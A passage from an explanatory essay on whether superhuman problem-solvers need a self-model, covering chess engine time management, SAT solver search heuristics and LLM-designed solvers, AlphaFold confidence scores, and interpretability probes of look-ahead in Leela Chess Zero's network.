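- The first rises from 0.58 to as much as 1.68 if the evaluation has fallen since the previous move or since earlier rounds.
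- The second is lower if the best move has stayed the same for more than eight rounds.
- The third rises with the number of recent changes of best move, and older changes count for less.

Suppose the allowance is ten seconds, the engine runs on one processor thread, and the best move was stable at the end of its previous search. If the evaluation is steady and the best move has not changed for a long time, the formula gives about 5 seconds. If the evaluation has fallen sharply and the best move changed once, in the latest round, it gives about 92 seconds, though a separate maximum may end the search sooner. The search can also end after 65 percent of its time if at least 97 percent of the positions examined followed from the best move.

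Leela Chess Zero's *PR1195* describes a time manager that estimates three properties of the engine: its speed, the share of its search tree that it can reuse after each move, and the share of its planned time that it actually uses. These estimates start at 20,000 positions a second, 50 percent and 70 percent, and the engine updates them during the game.

With 600 seconds and 30 expected moves left, for example, the engine can examine 12 million new positions, or 400,000 per move. Half of each tree is expected to come from the previous search, so the target size is 800,000 positions. If the tree already has 400,000, the engine needs 400,000 more, which take 20 seconds. It divides this time by 0.7, because searches usually end early, and allots about 29 seconds to the move.

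Searches end early when no other move can catch up with the most-visited one. If a program has run 10,000 simulations in five seconds and has two seconds left, it should run about 4,000 more, so further searching cannot change a move that leads by 4,500 visits. Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested versions of this rule in the Go program Orego. Each version played 5,000 games against the program GNU Go on a 13×13 board, with 30 seconds for all of Orego's moves in a game.

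| Orego's time management | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Divide the remaining time by the expected number of moves | 25.5% |
| Also stop when no rival can catch up | 25.3% |
| Also plan longer searches, to use the time saved | 36.7% |
| Also stop when a rival is merely unlikely to catch up | 39.1% |

Stopping early did not help by itself, because the saved time accumulated until late in the game. Once the program planned for the savings, the total improvement was about 110 Elo points. The full method also won 65 percent of games at Connect-4 and 55 percent at Othello against a program that simply divided its time.

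### A minimal self-model, or bookkeeping?

These engines contain at least two of the six kinds of self-model. Stockfish's count of how often its best move has changed and Leela's measured speed are records of the program's own computation, like AlphaZero's visit counts. Stockfish also has a crude estimate of its own accuracy. It keeps tables of how far its quick evaluation has differed from the results of deeper search, sorted by features such as the pawn structure, and uses them to correct its evaluation of similar positions.

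Performance depends on such records, but time management contributes only modestly. With a fixed time per move, Orego needed 49 seconds per game to play as well as it did in 30 with the full method, so a computer 1.6 times as fast would have made up the difference. AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish allowed one minute for every move, so dividing time well between moves played no part in its victory. The visit counts inside the search matter more, because without them PUCT could not distinguish a well-explored move from a neglected one, although alpha-beta search to a fixed depth does not need them.

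Some of the information would be equally useful to another program. If Stockfish keeps changing its best move, the position is probably difficult for other engines too. Speed estimates, however, are specific to the engine. Leela's initial figure of 20,000 positions a second would be far too low for Stockfish, which examines millions. The estimate also needs to be accurate for Leela itself. Its developers tried starting from four times the speed measured in the first second, but this did not work well because the engine is much slower at the beginning of a game.

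This information could be called a self-model because it concerns one particular program on one particular machine, comes from measurement and changes what the program does. Chess with a clock is also not fully closed, because the best moment to stop depends on how fast the solver is. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the field, describes an agent making such choices as "reasoning about its own reasoning".

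The case for calling it bookkeeping is that the engine only applies fixed rules to a few numbers and tables. A car's trip computer also measures fuel consumption and predicts how far the car can go. Leela can use its speed estimate to set a time budget, but not to work out that a faster computer would help. Programmers, not the engine, worked out why it should spend more time when its best move keeps changing. This last point is weaker for programs that learn when to stop, such as the one Callaway and colleagues trained, or a game-playing network that learned to stall for thinking time.

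Both descriptions fit the same code, and neither does much to support the necessity claim. Chess engines are superhuman without a self-model unless a speed estimate and some counters count as one. If those do count, a solver needs very little to have a self-model, and certainly doesn't need a self-concept.

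## SAT solvers that steer by their own search history

Chess engines keep a few counters of their own computation, mostly to decide when to stop. SAT solvers rely on such records much more. The history of the search largely determines which variable a solver tries next, which intermediate results it keeps and when it restarts.

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Solvers receive the formula as a list of clauses, each a set of literals joined by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause, and a formula with no such assignment is unsatisfiable. Circuit designers, for example, can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when two circuits give different outputs for some input. If a solver proves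 the formula unsatisfiable, the circuits always agree.

### Clause learning, step by step

The most widely used method, according to Zhang, Chen and Cai (2024), in *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL*, is conflict-driven clause learning. It repeats five steps:

1. Decide. The solver picks a variable that has no value yet and guesses one. Each guess starts a new decision level.
2. Propagate. If all literals but one in a clause are false, the last one must be true. The solver follows these forced assignments until nothing more follows or a clause has only false literals, which is a conflict.
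3. Analyse. The solver traces the conflict back to the assignments that caused it.
4. Learn. It adds a clause that rules out that combination.
5. Jump back. It undoes guesses until the new clause forces a value, then returns to step 2.

The formula is satisfiable if the solver gives every variable a value without a conflict, and unsatisfiable if a conflict arises when the solver has no guesses left to undo.

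Take a formula with four clauses:

1. not a, or b
2. not a, or c
3. not b, or not c, or d
4. not e, or not b, or not d

Suppose the solver guesses that e is true. Nothing follows, so it guesses that a is true, and now everything else follows:

| Level | Assignment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e is true | guess |
| 2 | a is true | guess |
| 2 | b is true | clause 1 |
| 2 | c is true | clause 2 |
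| 2 | d is true | clause 3 |

All three literals in clause 4 are now false. The analysis works backwards from this clause, replacing each forced assignment with its reason. Clause 3 forced d, and combining clauses 3 and 4 gives "not e, or not b, or not c". Clause 2 forced c, which gives "not e, or not b, or not a". Clause 1 forced b, which leaves "not e, or not a". The analysis stops here because only one variable from level 2 remains. This stopping place is the first unique implication point. *SAT solving techniques* (Abraham, 2018) cites experiments in which it clearly beat the alternatives.

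The solver adds "not e, or not a" to the formula and jumps back to level 1, where only e has a value. The new clause forces a to be false, and setting b to false then satisfies every clause. If the solver had made twenty unrelated guesses between e and a, it would have undone all of them in the same jump. The learned clause follows from the original four, so it remains valid whatever the solver guesses later.

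### Rules that read the search history

These steps don't determine which variable to guess, which value to give it, which learned clauses to keep or when to abandon a line of search. No known method is fast on every formula, so solvers make these choices by rules of thumb, most of which use the solver's own search history.

The best-known rule for choosing a variable is VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum). In a common version, the solver updates the score s of every variable after each conflict:

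s ← 0.95 · s + b

Here b is 1 if the variable took part in the conflict analysis and 0 otherwise. The solver guesses a value for the unassigned variable with the highest score. In the example all five variables took part, so their scores stay equal, but in a formula with a million variables most conflicts involve only a small fraction of them. A point loses half its value after about 14 conflicts, so the solver tends to pick variables from recent conflicts.

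Learning-rate branching instead prefers variables that often help to produce learned clauses. When a variable loses its value, the solver works out a learning rate r for the period in which it had one:

r = (learned clauses the variable helped to produce) / (all clauses learned in that period)

It then updates the variable's score Q with a step size α, which starts at 0.4 and shrinks during the search:

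Q ← (1 − α) · Q + α · r

If a variable with a score of 0.1 helped to produce 5 of the last 20 learned clauses, r is 0.25 and the score rises to 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.16. After choosing a variable, the solver usually gives it the value it last had.

Solvers score a learned clause by its literal block distance, the number of different decision levels among its literals. In "not e, or not a", e has level 1 and a has level 2, so the distance is 2. Clauses with a low distance tend to be more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that clauses with a distance of 3 took part in later conflict analyses about a quarter as often as clauses with a distance of 2, and clauses with a distance of 7 took part 7 percent as often.

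The solver Glucose also uses this distance to decide when to restart, which means undoing every guess but keeping the scores, saved values and learned clauses. In its usual setting it restarts when:

0.8 × (average distance of the last 50 learned clauses) > (average distance of all learned clauses)

If the overall average is 8 and the last 50 clauses average 11, the left side is 8.8, which exceeds 8, so the solver restarts. This is a form of metareasoning, though the rule only compares the recent average with the overall one and never calculates the value of a computation. Modern solvers may restart hundreds of times a second.

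These records of the solver's own computation are the simplest kind of self-model. A SAT solver doesn't estimate its own accuracy and doesn't need to. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by plugging it into the formula, and when a solver in a competition answers "unsatisfiable", it also gives a proof that a separate program checks.

### Making the solver forget

The first test of whether performance depends on these records is to compare restart rules that read them with rules that don't. A traditional choice is the Luby sequence, which restarts on a fixed timetable of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, multiplied by some number of conflicts. Abraham cites a 2002 study in which restart rules that responded to the search improved performance by 40 to 65 percent over this timetable. In a later comparison inside Glucose, several responsive rules also beat fixed ones. Another experiment disabled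 features of the solver MiniSat one at a time. Clause learning mattered most and VSIDS came second. (Abraham also lists an unpublished 2007 paper suggesting that VSIDS does no better than choosing variables at random.)

Zhang and colleagues tested memory more directly by making Kissat-MAB, which won the main track of the 2021 SAT Competition, occasionally discard one kind of information when it restarted. The table shows their combined results on 800 formulas from the 2020 and 2021 competitions.

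| What the solver forgot | Satisfiable formulas solved | Unsatisfiable formulas solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 293 | 268 | 561 |
| Variable scores | 302 | 274 | 576 |
| Saved values | 298 | 272 | 570 |
| Learned clauses | 301 | 246 | 547 |

Forgetting the scores or saved values improved the solver's performance slightly. The gains may be a little overstated, since Zhang and colleagues ran each version once and reported the best of ten settings for how often to forget. Forgetting was also rare, typically three times per formula for the scores, and the solver could rebuild them in between. Performance was much worse when forgetting replaced every ordinary restart.

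Losing learned clauses did the most damage, but only on unsatisfiable formulas. A learned clause is a fact about the formula rather than the solver, which is why copies of a solver running in parallel with different settings can exchange clauses. When Zhang and colleagues added clause sharing to a parallel version of Kissat-MAB, it solved more unsatisfiable formulas and almost the same number of satisfiable ones.

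Variable scores reflect where the search has been, which can keep the solver stuck in one part of a formula. *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) discusses "pitfall formulas", which have a hard part and an easy part. The solver runs into conflicts mainly in the hard part, which raises the scores of the variables there and sends it back to the same place after every restart. Solvers that use VSIDS and ordinary restarts almost always take exponential time on these formulas, but almost always take only polynomial time if they also reset the scores at restarts.

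Liu and colleagues then built a controller that decides at each restart whether to randomise the scores. It measures how many clauses the solver has learned per guess since the last restart and compares this rate with a running average. If the rate is above average, the controller counts its latest choice as a success. It favours the option with the better record but keeps trying the other.

On 500 formulas from Bitcoin mining, the controller raised the number MapleSAT solved from 13 to all 500. It worked only when it gave less weight to older successes and failures. Otherwise, it learned early on that resets were not useful and hardly used them later, when they would have helped. On 2023 competition formulas, the controller raised the number MapleSAT solved from 144 to 164 but lowered the number CaDiCaL solved from 253 to 240.

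Long-lived scores are useful on ordinary formulas but not crucial. When MapleSAT reset them at half of all restarts, it solved 166 formulas from the 2022 competition instead of 178. None of these experiments copied one solver's scores into another, which would directly test whether the scores describe the formula or the solver.

### The Pythagorean triples proof and the 2026 competition

These solvers handle industrial formulas with more than a million variables and 10 million clauses, according to Abraham. They have also settled open problems in mathematics. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used them on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The question is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour.

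The formula has one variable per number, which is true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of them to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. To prove this, the researchers split the problem into about a million cases and ran solvers on 800 processor cores for about two days. The proof is about 200 terabytes long.

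The annual SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average run time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that entered its own solver, Mallob, gives these winners for 2026:

| Track | Winner | Formulas solved | Time limit per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (sequential solvers) | satsuma-iter+kissat | 276 | 5,000 seconds |
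| Parallel, 32 cores | mallob-quick | 300 | 1,000 seconds |
| Cloud, 800 cores | mallob-quick | 301 | 200 seconds |

Mallob was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track. For 2026 its developers added Satsuma, a tool that looks for symmetries in the formula so the solver doesn't have to search equivalent cases separately. These symmetries don't depend on the search history.

### Language models that rewrite solvers

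Until recently, experts designed the rules that use a solver's search history, but language models have taken over part of this work. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe AutoModSAT, which uses a language model to rewrite seven functions of a simplified solver. One of the restart rules it produced keeps a fast and a slow average of literal block distance. The solver restarts fully if the fast average is more than 1.2 times the slow one, and partially if it is only slightly higher. Sun and colleagues caution that nobody can explain the particular constants.

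On 11 sets of formulas, the rewritten solvers' PAR-2 scores were about 40 percent lower than the original solver's. They also beat the standard versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL by more than 30 percent on average. But on one set, a version of Kissat with tuned settings did much better, mainly because it skipped two kinds of preprocessing that AutoModSAT could not switch off.

AE-Kissat-MAB, which won the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition, was partly designed by a language model. Hang Ding and colleagues used the model to help evolve a population of solvers from existing code. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, report that AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 of 400 formulas, while the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321. Its lead came from satisfiable formulas, of which it solved 173 and Kissat-public solved 163.

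*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that rewrites whole solvers containing tens of thousands of lines of code. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 competition and ran for 70 cycles. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote the code. The new solver then had to compile, pass 115 small tests and give correct, checkable answers on a larger set. If it did, 800 computers ran it on the 400 formulas from 2024 in about an hour, and the planning model received the results.

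SATLUTION did not enter the 2025 competition, but Yu and colleagues later ran its solvers on that year's formulas. The best solved 347, while AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 and Kissat-public 331 on the same computers.

The newest approach replaces general solvers with ones specialized for a single family of formulas. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to write solvers from scratch for each of 189 families, where the formulas in a family share a common origin. The agent saw 80 percent of a family's formulas, had two hours of working time, and could submit up to ten versions for evaluation. The researchers tested its solvers on the remaining formulas. Each run cost $37 on average.

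In 64 percent of families, the specialist beat whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the training formulas. The average speed-up across all families was 12-fold, or 5-fold including the time to check the answers. One specialist recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by showing that they require more rooks than the rows can hold. Specialists can be brittle. In one family, the test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike anything the agent had seen, and the specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the general solvers.

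About 42 percent of the specialists do not use clause learning, and only 16 percent rely on it alone. So for many families of formulas, knowledge of what the formula means can replace a record of the search.

Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred early specialists into a general-purpose solver, which they say won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They do not say which ranking they mean, but it was not the overall main track, since they list satsuma-iter+kissat as its winner. Under the 2026 rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers have separate sub-tracks and cannot win the regular prizes.

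### When the designer knows more about the solver than the solver does

SATLUTION's planning model could read the solver's source code, its results on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, its memory use and a list of past failures. The finished solver has none of this information. The language model does not run when the solver works on a new formula, so it is not part of the system that produces the answer. It plays the same role as the human developers who tune Stockfish.

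But the two can also run at the same time. Green and colleagues simulated computers that design a specialist while formulas are waiting. With more than 2,000 formulas to solve, some form of specialisation was the best choice for most families, whatever the number of cores. In one arrangement, half the cores start solving with the first version while the others continue to improve it, and each better version replaces the last. The language model is then part of the running solver, and one part of the system holds an exact description of another. This comes close to the fifth kind of self-model, a formal description of one's own program, although the language model edits the code without proving theorems about it.

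It is harder to say how much the pair depends on this knowledge. Green and colleagues found that the agents' first submissions were already 1.7 times as fast as the best general solver, and full runs reached 4.4 times. Some of that gain presumably came from feedback on how the solver behaved, but the agents also had more time to work.

Yu and colleagues removed SATLUTION's starting rules, which human researchers had written to explain the basics of SAT and forbid shortcuts such as guessing the answer. In 20 cycles without them, 7 solvers failed and 8 were much slower. Agents that relied only on rules drawn from their own experience also did consistently worse, so learning from their mistakes did not replace what people already knew about SAT.

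Most of this information would be equally useful to a different designer. SATLUTION labels each version of the solver and its results, but a human engineer could use the same files. The language model also started by reading solvers that people had written. There was little information about the designer itself, though Green and colleagues' agents could check how much working time and how many submissions they had left, as a chess engine can check its clock.

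## Protein structure predictors that estimate their own error

Checking a predicted protein structure, unlike checking a SAT solver's answer, takes a laboratory experiment, and people usually predict the structure to avoid that experiment. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, therefore gives each part of a structure a confidence score. On its face, this score is an estimate of the solver's own accuracy, one of the six kinds of self-model.

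### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and most proteins fold into a particular shape. AlphaFold takes the sequence of residues and a set of related sequences, aligned so that corresponding residues line up. It returns three-dimensional coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, as the review *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling* describes. The related sequences help because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. Laboratories have determined about 230,000 structures (Cazals and Sarti, 2026, *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*), whereas the public database of AlphaFold predictions holds more than 200 million.

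A protein's shape depends on its chemistry and its surroundings. Some proteins switch between two shapes, some change shape when they bind to a partner, and some have no fixed shape. None of this depends on which program makes the prediction, so the problem is closed, like chess, although the correct answers come from experiments instead of rules.

### Results from CASP16 and CASP17

The standard test is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect protein sequences whose structures are not yet public, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

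The assessors of the 2024 round consider structure prediction nearly solved for single domains, the parts of a protein that fold as a unit. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best prediction for each target had the right overall fold. Predictors still had trouble with artificially shortened proteins, irregular stretches and shape changes caused by binding.

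Complexes of several molecules are much harder. More than 30 percent of the targets were very difficult, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. One group succeeded on over 60 percent of the targets in which an antibody binds to its antigen, without using AlphaFold as its main tool. CASP (2026) sees signs of a "performance plateau" in these results and devoted the 2026 round to problems on which deep learning still does badly. In its call for targets, CASP said that, as a rule of thumb, a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can model it well.

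Results from that round, CASP17, came out at the end of November 2026. Xinhua reporters 毛 and 杨 (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins and for protein complexes overall. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel, assesses their candidates and picks one. These rankings don't show how much accuracy has improved since 2024. Outside CASP, Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug design, reported in February 2026 that its new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard benchmark of proteins bound to other molecules.

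### How the confidence score works

The quantity AlphaFold estimates is the local distance difference test, or LDDT. It measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. For each atom, one lists its neighbours in the experimental structure and checks whether the predicted distance to each is right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the share of these checks that the prediction passes. Take an atom with five neighbours:

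| True distance (Å) | Predicted distance (Å) | Error (Å) | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4 of 4 |
| 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3 of 4 |
| 7.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 2 of 4 |
| 9.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 1 of 4 |
| 10.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 0 of 4 |

The prediction passes 10 of 20 checks, so the LDDT is 0.5, or 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

The predicted LDDT, or pLDDT, is AlphaFold's estimate of a residue's LDDT when the true distances between atoms are unknown. A separate part of the network, the confidence head, calculates it from the 384 numbers that represent each residue inside AlphaFold 2, as Cazals and Sarti explain. AlphaFold trains on proteins whose structures are known, so the training program can calculate the real LDDT of each prediction, and the head learns to predict it. If the head gave a pLDDT of 85 to a residue whose real LDDT was 50, training would lower its output for similar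 cases.

DeepMind calls scores of 90 or more very high, 70 to 90 high, 50 to 70 low, and below 50 very low. A score above 70 usually means the backbone of the chain is right but some side chains are misplaced, according to EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the database. In many well-studied organisms, 30 to 40 percent of residues score below 70.

Because pLDDT is local, two domains can both score well and still be in the wrong position relative to each other. AlphaFold estimates errors in relative position with a separate output, the predicted aligned error. The pTM score condenses these estimates into one number for the whole structure, and ipTM does the same for the interfaces between the molecules in a complex.

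### What the estimate is used for

Structure predictors usually produce several candidates and need a way to choose among them. AlphaFold 2 ranks its candidates for single proteins by pLDDT. Boltz-1, another predictor, uses 0.8 × pLDDT + 0.2 × pTM, with both on a scale of 0 to 1, according to *CONFIDE* (2025). A candidate with a pLDDT of 0.90 and a pTM of 0.60 scores 0.84, while one with 0.85 for both scores 0.85, so Boltz-1 ranks the second higher.

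Confidence estimates were also used to select training data. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, ran an early version of AlphaFold 2 on about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions and trained the network again on a mixture of these and experimental structures. The system's estimates of its own accuracy therefore affected the structures it later produced.

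Laboratories also use the confidence scores when a predicted structure helps them interpret their measurements, because the structure helps more if they give less weight to its unreliable parts. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025) measured this for AlphaFold 3 in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*. The average usefulness score of its structures was 13.0 without weighting, 16.3 with one confidence value per residue and 17.6 with one per atom, a total improvement of about 35 percent.

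### How accurate the estimates are

Fadini and colleagues also compared pLDDT with the real LDDT for 54 groups on 93 targets. All the best results came from the 25 groups that mostly gave a separate score for each atom, and the top groups had all used AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. Scoring atoms separately explains only part of AlphaFold 3's advantage over AlphaFold 2. Few groups seem to have changed the scores they got from AlphaFold, so the comparison was largely between these two programs.

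Choosing the best of many candidates is harder than scoring one. In another part of CASP16, groups had to pick the five best structures from a pool of about 8,000 that AlphaFold 2 had generated for each target. The most successful selection for each target actually ranked, on average, 147th by one measure and 62nd by another. These ranks understate the selectors' skill because some pools contained many near-identical structures.

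Confidence scores for complexes, such as ipTM, rank predictions well but aren't probabilities, although users often read an ipTM of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance that the predicted interface is correct. "Correct" can mean acceptable, medium or high quality, and fewer predictions pass the stricter standards, so one number can't be the probability of all three. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) converts the scores into probabilities by fitting a never-decreasing curve from the score to the share of predictions that passed each standard, using predictions with known answers.

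The curve worked on complexes similar to those it was fitted on. But when the researchers fitted it on general complexes and applied it to 304 others from the AlphaFold database, it did worse than the raw score at the two lower standards. About 30 complexes with known structures from the new group were enough to improve on the raw score's calibration, so a person with that many can learn something about AlphaFold's error rate on a new class of targets that isn't in AlphaFold's output.

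### Confident mistakes

Some wrong structures get high confidence scores. Sarti and Cazals (2026) describe two recurring kinds in AlphaFold 2's predictions in *Fold or flop*: helices of 100 to 300 residues, often with sharp bends, and beta solenoids, in which the chain winds into a coil. Many are physically implausible, yet they frequently score above 70. Sarti and Cazals also cite work in which changing only five residues could drastically alter a protein's structure, while AlphaFold 2's confidence often stayed about the same.

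High confidence doesn't mean that AlphaFold can predict the effect of a mutation either. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes of shape at mutated residues. AlphaFold 3's predictions were no more accurate where its pLDDT was higher, and restricting the comparison to structures scoring at least 90 didn't improve the results. One possible reason is that LDDT doesn't penalize small errors. A prediction with every distance wrong by 0.3 ångströms still scores 100, but an error of that size can hide the whole effect of a mutation.

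EMBL-EBI gives two reasons for a low AlphaFold confidence score. The region may have no fixed shape, or it may have one that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict. A biologist can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects a property of the protein or a weakness in the prediction.

### The system's error or the protein's difficulty?

The argument for calling pLDDT a self-model starts with its training target, LDDT, which depends on both the protein and the program predicting its structure. If two programs predict the same protein and only one gets it right, their correct LDDT scores differ, so a head whose only input was the protein would be wrong about at least one of them. AlphaFold's head was trained on AlphaFold's own errors, and its input is the same internal numbers that AlphaFold uses to produce the structure.

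A confidence head trained on one system's errors can still learn mostly about proteins. Regions without a fixed shape are hard for every predictor, and low pLDDT identifies them so well that AlphaFold 2 beat IUPred2, a program designed to find them, on one benchmark that Sarti and Cazals cite. They also note that where AlphaFold 2's average confidence is high, its structures differ little from those of trRosetta, another predictor. So its confidence carries a good deal of information about what another program will do. A shortage of related sequences also handicaps any program that relies on the same databases as AlphaFold.

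Disorder, the lack of a fixed shape, can't explain every low confidence score. It is an unlikely explanation for the many low-scoring residues that lie deep inside compact proteins or are isolated among high-scoring neighbours.

Programs with no access to AlphaFold's internal numbers can also assess its predictions. Sarti and Cazals built abstraqt, which uses only how densely residues are packed around each position and compares the pattern with 100,000 labelled examples. It gives low scores to the implausible helices that pLDDT misses. They could not measure its overall accuracy because the labels are unreliable, so it is better evidence that pLDDT has a gap than that abstraqt could replace it. The SHORTLE group at CASP16 used no deep learning. It scored structures with statistics, compared the results with those for 6,000 high-quality experimental structures, and was the most consistent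 group at picking good candidates across target types.

If the head's access to the network gave it a large advantage, it should beat outside scoring programs. Fadini and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's pLDDT was roughly on par with specialised scoring programs for residues at the interfaces of the complexes it predicted. Many of those programs had the advantage of comparing structures submitted by different groups, which AlphaFold could not do. AlphaFold 2's own scores beat the outside groups at choosing among complexes of different proteins, but most of the groups beat its scores for single proteins.

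A sharper test would use proteins on which two predictors disagree. If each confidence head lowered its score only where its own structure was wrong, the scores would reflect the errors of that particular predictor. Similar scores from both heads, whichever structure was right, would reflect how difficult the protein is. On present evidence, pLDDT seems to reflect both. It is still a self-model in the broad sense, because it estimates the accuracy of AlphaFold's own answer and AlphaFold uses it to rank candidates. But it contains nothing about AlphaFold as a program in the world, which a self-concept would require.

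### AlphaFold without its confidence head

In AlphaFold 2, the confidence head takes the network's internal activations as input, and its output does not affect the predicted coordinates. Deleting the head from the trained network would leave every candidate structure unchanged.

Training a network without the head from the start could give a different result, because learning to predict errors might also improve the numbers the network uses to compute the structure. Ibex, which predicts antibody structures, may already show that learning to predict errors isn't essential. *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models* (2026) suggests that Ibex's developers may have trained its confidence head with the rest of the network frozen. If they did, training the head had no effect on its predicted structures, but the details of Ibex's training aren't public.

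Without the head, AlphaFold would need another way to choose between candidates, and *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) shows that the alternatives can work poorly. In the benchmark, coding agents predicted CASP16 structures without specialised neural networks. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 out of 100 on a standard measure of backbone accuracy when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. Traditional physics-based scores were barely more reliable than a coin toss at picking the better of two attempts by the same agent. SHORTLE's success suggests that a good statistical score can do this job without a confidence head, but building such a score into the running system would again give the solver an estimate of its own accuracy.

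A version of AlphaFold that returned a single structure and no score would have no estimate of its own error. On single proteins, it would probably still deserve the superhuman rating that Morris and colleagues gave AlphaFold, but its users would no longer know which 30 to 40 percent of the residues to distrust.

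## Game-playing networks that represent their own future moves

AlphaFold's estimate of its own error is easy to find because engineers built an output for it. A system's forecast of its own moves, another of the six kinds of self-model, usually has no such output. A chess program with an explicit search stores its expected continuation in the search tree, but its neural network outputs only a policy and a value for the current position. If the network also predicts its later moves, that prediction is somewhere in its activations.

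Researchers have looked for representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero's network and in small networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. Leela is superhuman only with its search. A bot that played directly from the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network, without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is clearly below the best human players, according to Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The Leela results below therefore concern only one component of a superhuman program.

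### Probing, patching and ablation

Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that holds 768 numbers for every square of the board after each layer. Researchers can train a probe to predict a future move from some of these numbers. If the probe is accurate, the network may have computed the move, or the probe may have computed it from information about the pieces. To tell which, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw board, and compare the accuracies.

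Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers take a position and make a small change that alters the best move, such as adding a pawn. They run the network on both versions. Then they run it on the original again, but replace the activations at one place, such as one square in one layer, with those from the altered version. If the probability of the best move in the original position falls sharply, the output depends on information stored at that place.

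Ablation sets a number to zero instead of replacing it. It is especially useful for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between squares. For each position, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and zeroing a weight stops the head from copying information between those squares in that direction.

Both methods measure the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.

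### Leela's next move but one

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a much weaker network fails, and in which the opponent's reply is easy to predict. They count each side's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent replies.

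In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate by moving to h4. Patching h4 in the middle layers made Leela much less likely to play the knight move, although no piece moves to h4 until White's next turn. Across the whole set of puzzles, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Among squares that had not been altered and were not the target of the first or third move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 37 percent.

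One attention head, L12H12, often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, in effect using the result of looking ahead to choose the current move. Zeroing the single attention weight between those two squares, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. This had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

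The researchers also identified heads that attend to squares a particular piece's move apart: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela's network therefore seems to compute what a piece would do from its new square.

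A probe given the first move's target square identified the third move's target square in 92 percent of puzzles that it had not seen in training. The same kind of probe, trained on a network with random weights, was correct in 15 percent.

These results come from positions chosen because they require look-ahead, most of which involve sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47 percent in the original collection. When the reply lands on a different square, the effects are weaker, and zeroing the single weight in attention head L12H12 has less effect than zeroing all the head's other weights.

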